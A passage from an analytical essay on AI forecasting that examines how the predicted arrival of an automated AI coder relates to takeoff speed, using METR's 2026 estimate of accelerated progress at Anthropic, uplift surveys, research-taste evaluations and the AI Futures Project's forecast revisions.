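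Lifland adjusted the two forecasts separately in December 2025. He moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He also cut the median time between the Automated Coder and superintelligence to two years, down from about five in the model. These adjustments don't specify a joint distribution, so someone who wants his probability of a fast takeoff if the Automated Coder arrives in 2028 would have to guess how they combine.

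The reasons behind such adjustments can also link the forecasts. Lifland thinks unknown mistakes probably make the model too fast in both stages, although he sees stronger reasons to shorten takeoff overall. If he is right about the mistakes, some futures have both a later arrival and a slower takeoff than the model predicts, a link that two separate adjustments can't represent.

Davidson's personal forecast has the same gap. He adjusted his simulated takeoffs by eye, partly to allow for sudden jumps in capability and for delays in training and deploying AI. This moved the 10th percentile from 0.8 to 0.3 years and the 90th from 12.5 to 20 years, while the median stayed at about 3 years. Since he didn't adjust individual runs, there is no way to know whether the added 20-year takeoffs start in the 2030s or the 2060s.

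A forecaster can recover the missing covariance by giving a third distribution, for the date of superintelligence. That date is the arrival date plus the takeoff duration, so

Var(superintelligence date) = Var(arrival date) + Var(duration) + 2 Cov(arrival date, duration)

In the example that opened this section, the variance is 9 for the arrival date and 4 for the duration. If early arrival always comes with fast takeoff, superintelligence arrives in 2029 or 2039, which has a variance of 25, so the covariance is (25 − 9 − 4)/2 = 6. If arrival and duration are unrelated, the variance of the superintelligence date is 13 and the covariance is zero. If early arrival always comes with slow takeoff, the variance of the superintelligence date is 1 and the covariance is −6.

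This works only if the three distributions come from one consistent set of beliefs. Distributions drawn by eye could easily imply an impossible correlation. The result would also be very sensitive to the tails. In December, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after 2085, and the variance would depend heavily on how long after 2085 he had in mind.

The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues used only the runs that matched METR's estimate, so it preserves any link between arrival and takeoff in the model. However, such runs were rare in the August version. If only 100 of 10,000 runs matched, an estimated probability of 50% would have a standard error of 5 percentage points from random sampling alone. A few unusual combinations of inputs could also strongly influence the joint distribution.

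### Correlation between forecasters

The correlations discussed so far describe how one forecaster's expectations for takeoff depend on the arrival date. A separate correlation, across forecasters, measures whether people who expect AI to arrive earlier also expect faster takeoffs. The two correlations can have opposite signs.

Suppose Carol thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in 2028, with a three-year takeoff, or in 2032, with a five-year takeoff. Dan thinks it is equally likely to arrive in 2034, with a one-year takeoff, or in 2038, with a three-year takeoff. Both think that an earlier arrival would mean a faster takeoff. Yet Carol's average arrival date is earlier than Dan's (2030 against 2036), and her average takeoff is slower (four years against two). Pooling all four futures would give a negative covariance between date and duration.

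The AI Futures Project's forecasts mostly follow the more familiar pattern. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's adjusted median for the Automated Coder was 2030, and his median time from there to superintelligence was a year and a half. Lifland's medians were mid-2032 and two years. In August 2026, Lifland raised his estimates for research taste, Kokotajlo left his unchanged, and Halstead gave his first set. The last column below assumes that ideas get harder to find at the same rate for all three, with a β of 0.315.

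| Forecaster | Improvement in taste per year of progress | Best researchers' advantage over the median | Implied *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2.3 standard deviations | 4-fold | 1.07 |
| Halstead | 2.69 standard deviations | 4.35-fold | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo | 3 standard deviations | 4-fold | 0.89 |

Halstead is much closer to Kokotajlo than to Lifland on whether better taste alone would make progress accelerate. But three people are too few to establish a general pattern, and their estimates aren't independent. They work on the same model, discuss the same evidence and influence one another's estimates. For example, Halstead and Lifland both drew on the forthcoming evaluation of research taste.

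One commenter on the AI Futures Project's April update gave dates close to Lifland's, but put Automated Coder slightly earlier and TED-AI slightly later, and so expected a slower takeoff than Lifland did.

By November, the project's forecasters disagreed much less about arrival. Lifland and colleagues all thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, but their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Most of their remaining disagreement is therefore about takeoff, and differences in arrival date explain little of it.

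## When evidence for an earlier date is also evidence for a faster takeoff

An observation changes a forecast only by changing the estimates of that forecast's inputs. If the Automated Coder turns out to need less effective compute than expected, it should arrive sooner, but the takeoff after it hardly changes. If AI turns out to speed up research more than expected, both forecasts change, because AI keeps speeding up research after that milestone.

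Most observations could be evidence about several inputs. Redwood Research estimated that AI's 50% time horizon on easy-to-check software tasks was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The forecaster had expected a factor of about 4, so he concluded that AI was further along than he had thought, and more useful at a given level of ability. He therefore also expected faster progress for the rest of the year. That inference depends on the research feedback loop. If more useful AI did little to speed up AI research, the same surprise would have changed only his estimate of where AI stands.

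### Two explanations for a doubled pace

Suppose the Automated Coder is 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute beyond today's best AI, and superintelligence is 4 OOMs beyond that. Effective compute has been growing by 1 OOM a year, so a forecaster expects the Automated Coder in 2 years and a takeoff lasting 4 years. Then a measurement suggests that progress over the past year was twice as fast as usual.

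Measured growth of 2 OOMs a year could come from a temporary rise in spending, strong research feedback, or measurement error. If the cause is spending, growth stays at 2 OOMs a year for one more year and then falls back to 1. With strong feedback, it stays at 2 until the Automated Coder arrives and then rises to 4. The Automated Coder arrives in a year in both cases, but the takeoff lasts four years if the cause is spending and one year if it is feedback.

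The table imagines 100 futures, divided according to what the forecaster believed before the measurement.

| What is happening | Futures | Futures in which the measurement shows a doubling | Wait for the Automated Coder | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress as usual | 60 | 6 | 2 years | 4 years |
| Temporary rise in spending | 20 | 12 | 1 year | 4 years |
| Strong research feedback | 20 | 12 | 1 year | 1 year |

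Only 30 futures fit the measurement, and 12 of them have strong feedback, so the probability of strong feedback rises from 20% to 40%. Suppose the forecaster then sees the company's accounts. The accounts show ordinary spending growth in all 6 remaining futures with progress as usual, all 12 with strong feedback, and 2 of the 12 with a temporary rise, where the company has hidden the rise well.

| What the forecaster knows | Futures left | Chance of strong feedback | Average wait | Average takeoff |
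|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 100 | 20% | 1.6 years | 3.4 years |
| Progress seems to have doubled | 30 | 40% | 1.2 years | 2.8 years |
| The same, and spending looks ordinary | 20 | 60% | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| The same, and spending has jumped | 10 | 0% | 1 year | 4 years |

The measurement alone makes the expected date earlier and the expected takeoff shorter. Adding an explanation for the faster progress barely changes the expected date, but depending on the explanation, the expected takeoff either falls to 2.2 years or rises to 4, which is longer than before the measurement. The forecaster needs to know why progress was faster to learn much about takeoff.

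Anthropic's safety policy makes a similar distinction. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. AI, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, must also plausibly be the cause.

A trend can also steepen without any acceleration in its parts. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, and total growth sped up because Anthropic's share of the total rose. Someone who extrapolates revenue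 to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive could easily mistake this for faster progress in AI.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's November estimate is the closest real equivalent to the measurement in the example. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the design. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

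Other reasonable analyses of the data, which cover only tasks with clear answers, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

If the increase were a single jump, with ordinary progress otherwise, it would bring the Automated Coder closer without making later progress any faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see such a jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, but he argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out.

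METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. That rules out one kind of temporary rise in spending, but not a rise in the compute used for experiments.

Tadepalli thinks such a rise is very likely. If AI makes researchers more productive, each extra chip for experiments becomes more valuable, so the company should buy or reassign more of them. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If experiment compute were twice its usual trend, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast even if AI helped no more than before. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), he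 concludes that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

The table shows how fast progress would be with AI's contribution alone, where 1 is the old pace.

| Measured pace | If AI caused 80% of the increase | If AI caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.45 |
| 1.4 (with other developers' models) | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The top-left figure is far above that range, but the bottom row roughly matches it. Much of the surprise therefore depends on which models the analysis includes and how much extra compute went to experiments, and the public cannot check either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

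Extra experiment compute is hard to classify in the example, because AI's usefulness may have prompted the company to add it. Its effect on takeoff depends on whether the company can keep adding it at the same rate. If the company takes the chips from serving customers, it will soon run out of chips to move, and the effect on takeoff will be much like that of a temporary rise in spending.

If AI's help with research were decisive, the companies with the best internal AI should pull further ahead. Tadepalli points out that Google DeepMind, which he and others had written off, has caught up in public models, although its research automation results look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. He accepts that a gap in unreleased models probably remains, so this is only modest evidence against strong feedback.

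### The same acceleration with different takeoffs

Even if AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, that figure alone doesn't determine how much further acceleration to expect. The same speedup could come from a large amount of AI labour that has little effect on progress, or from a smaller amount that has a greater effect.

If software normally accounts for half of progress and the other half is unchanged, software must advance 2.4 times as fast to raise total progress to 1.7 times its normal rate. If software progress is proportional to labour raised to some exponent, the choice of exponent changes both the estimate of labour today and the effect of adding more later. The table does not account for ideas becoming harder to find.

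| Labour exponent | Increase in labour needed to explain today's pace | Effect of a further tenfold increase on software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80-fold | 1.6 times as fast |
| 0.5 | 6-fold | 3.2 times as fast |
| 0.8 | 3-fold | 6.3 times as fast |

All three rows fit METR's estimate equally well, so the estimate constrains the product of two shared inputs, AI's present help and the returns to labour, but not each input separately.

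Cotra does a similar calculation for doubling overall progress. She estimates that software would have to advance two to three times as fast, which, with an exponent of about 0.5, takes four to nine times the labour. She raises this to perhaps 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. The figure refers to researchers who do everything ten times as fast, since making teams ten times as large would help much less.

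Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This is the finding most relevant to takeoff, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. The finding also covers only a year, during which AI labour may grow much less than it would in a full takeoff.

### What surveys and trials of uplift add

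An independent measurement of how much AI helps would show which row of that table is most accurate. Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff now report. But those reports come from informal emoji polls on Slack, and METR treats them as very loose evidence.

Tadepalli tests such figures by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. Suppose AI made every researcher 7 times as fast. With Greenblatt's exponents, a company that lost its AI would need 7^(0.55/0.45), or about 11, times as much experiment compute to compensate. It should therefore be willing to lose 91% of its experiment compute rather than its AI or, by a similar calculation, 98% of its researchers. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's staff would agree to either trade.

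OpenAI asked its own researchers this kind of question. The median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3x. That speed-up is relative to using GPT-5.2, not to having no AI, so it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

Earlier surveys have similar problems. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Anthropic's staff put their coding uplift at 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another seven months later, while a METR study measured only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) also criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and said that people find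 it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends that an outside group question staff and managers, and that named leaders state their estimates using a precise definition.

Uplift is mainly evidence about when the Automated Coder will arrive, because it indicates how much progress is still needed. Low uplift suggests a later date than the staff polls imply, but its effect on the takeoff forecast depends on what else the forecaster believes. If AI really did cause most of Anthropic's acceleration despite low uplift, then a little AI labour has had a large effect, which puts the world near the bottom row of the table and implies a faster takeoff. Tadepalli instead infers from the low uplift that AI did not cause most of the acceleration, which implies a slower takeoff.

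### Automation and research taste

Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its research and development is evidence about a different input, how much progress it takes to automate more of the work. Fast automation shortens both the time until partial automation and the time from partial to full automation. In Mowshowitz's article, Benjamin Todd extrapolates Anthropic's data and finds that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of the year.

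Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, which is an obvious weakness in the design. The rating also does not show how much faster the work became. If staff hand over a task that took an hour a week, the automated share rises, but research hardly speeds up. And if the last tenth of the work needs an ability that AI lacks, extrapolating from the first quarter will give a date that is too early. The figure gives no evidence about the returns to research or what happens after full automation.

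Research taste has the most direct connection to takeoff. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested it on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The AI designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same separate coding agent ran the experiments in every test, so improvements in coding are not counted as improvements in taste. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, and that efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

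Doubling every three months is a 16-fold gain in a year. If progress was running at twice its old pace, that year counts as two years of ordinary progress, so the gain was about 4-fold per ordinary year. This is close to Kokotajlo's assumption of 3.8-fold and well above Lifland's 2.8-fold. At 1.4 times the old pace, the gain would be about 7-fold per ordinary year, higher than either assumes. The comparison is rough, because efficiency on eight tasks is not quite the same as taste as defined in the AI Futures Model.

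In that model, such a result should shorten takeoff considerably but change the date of the Automated Coder only a little. It doesn't show whether taste alone could sustain acceleration, or whether AI can plan research whose results take months to appear.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts four times since late 2025, and the two forecasts have not always moved together.

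| Revision | Arrival date | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3 to 5 years later than in the AI 2027 model | Slower |
| April 2026 | About a year and a half earlier | Almost unchanged |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Somewhat slower, because of retraining |
| November 2026 | Much earlier | Often under a year from superhuman research to TED-AI |

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes much of the December delay to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. That estimate concerns research feedback, so it is unsurprising that the predicted takeoff slowed too, although the new takeoff model also differed in other ways.

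The April revision was mostly about coding. The AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the gap between the two milestones stayed roughly the same. Kokotajlo made small changes to his takeoff inputs that sped up his forecast slightly, but the evidence about coding had little effect on what he expected after the Automated Coder.

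In August, new ways of estimating the Automated Coder's requirement made the forecast dates slightly earlier, while the new simulation of training runs made the forecast takeoff slower. Companies had always needed time to train their models, so the slower takeoff came from correcting an omission in the forecasting model, not from new evidence about AI.

November was different because METR's estimate bore directly on research feedback. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

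They then estimated the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation figures | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth of labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

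The first three methods assume no further speed-up from automation but still give dates in 2027 or 2028, so the early date is fairly robust to disagreement about how strong the feedback will be later. The takeoff forecast is not robust to that disagreement, because only the filtered runs extend much beyond the Superhuman AI Researcher, and METR's new estimate was unexpected under the model that produced those runs.

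A failed prediction is also evidence about the model. Under the August model, a speed-up this large had a 4% chance of occurring. Suppose a forecaster had thought the model was 90% likely to be broadly right, and that the speed-up had a 30% chance of occurring if the model was wrong. Out of 100 futures, the speed-up would occur in 3.6 where the model is right and 3 where it is wrong, so after seeing it, the forecaster should give the model about a 45% chance of being wrong. Selecting the surviving runs doesn't account for that chance.

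The history of the speed-up matters as well as its size. When Lifland and colleagues also required AI to have made progress 1.2 times as fast in May, their forecast takeoff became slower. Most of the runs that reached 1.7 in November had risen more steeply than from 1.2 to 1.7, so filtering on the November figure alone had selected unusually explosive futures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An earlier start would suggest a gentler rise to the same speed-up today, and so a slower takeoff.

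*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but worries that some people are overreacting, since small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change the date. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so someone who shares Tadepalli's doubts about the step from there to TED-AI can accept the whole report, move their date for the Superhuman AI Researcher several years earlier, and keep the same date for TED-AI. Takeoff, measured between those two milestones, would then be longer.

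Signs of a fast takeoff may also persuade companies or governments to slow AI development, and the takeoff could then be slower than people expected before they saw those signs. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. However, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in September to slow the improvement of its models.

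### Why older data cannot settle the question

Before AI did much of the research, companies added both researchers and chips every year, so we can learn little from their records about what would happen if only labour grew. Suppose a company's staff doubled and its compute quadrupled each year. In the table, research effort is the product of labour and compute, each raised to its own exponent.

| Labour exponent | Compute exponent | Growth of research effort in the past | Effect of 100 times the labour on the same chips |
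|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 2-fold a year | 2.5 times the effort |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 2-fold a year | 16 times the effort |

If ideas get harder to find at a rate β of 0.4, both rows give software growth of about 5.6-fold a year, close to the sixfold that Ho and colleagues estimated. We couldn't distinguish between the rows with any amount of data from those years. But once AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, progress speeds up if the labour exponent is 0.6 and slows down if it is 0.2.

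Forecasters normally test a model on past data, but Kwa writes in his research note for METR that this is "likely not feasible" for his model. Its main effect is the automation of AI research, and there was hardly any before 2025. A model could match the data for every year before then and still be badly wrong about takeoff.

Progress did accelerate in those years, but probably for other reasons. On three of four measures, Epoch AI found that a separate trend for reasoning models fitted the data best, with these models improving two to three times as fast as others. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Developers had begun to use more reinforcement learning, more compute for running models and longer written reasoning within the same few months, so Epoch AI could not separate the effects of these changes. A forecaster who attributed the acceleration to research feedback would have expected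 too fast a takeoff.

The data from 2026 include substantial automation, but they cover one year at one company, and if Tadepalli is right, experiment compute rose along with AI's help. The evidence would be much clearer if a company's stock of research chips stopped growing for a while, whether because of a shortage or the limits on research compute that Tadepalli thinks his result favours. In the example at the start of this section, growth falls back to 1 OOM a year once the extra spending ends, but rises to 4 if feedback is strong. If progress kept accelerating on a constant number of chips, that would be strong evidence for a fast takeoff, although much of the takeoff might already have happened by then.
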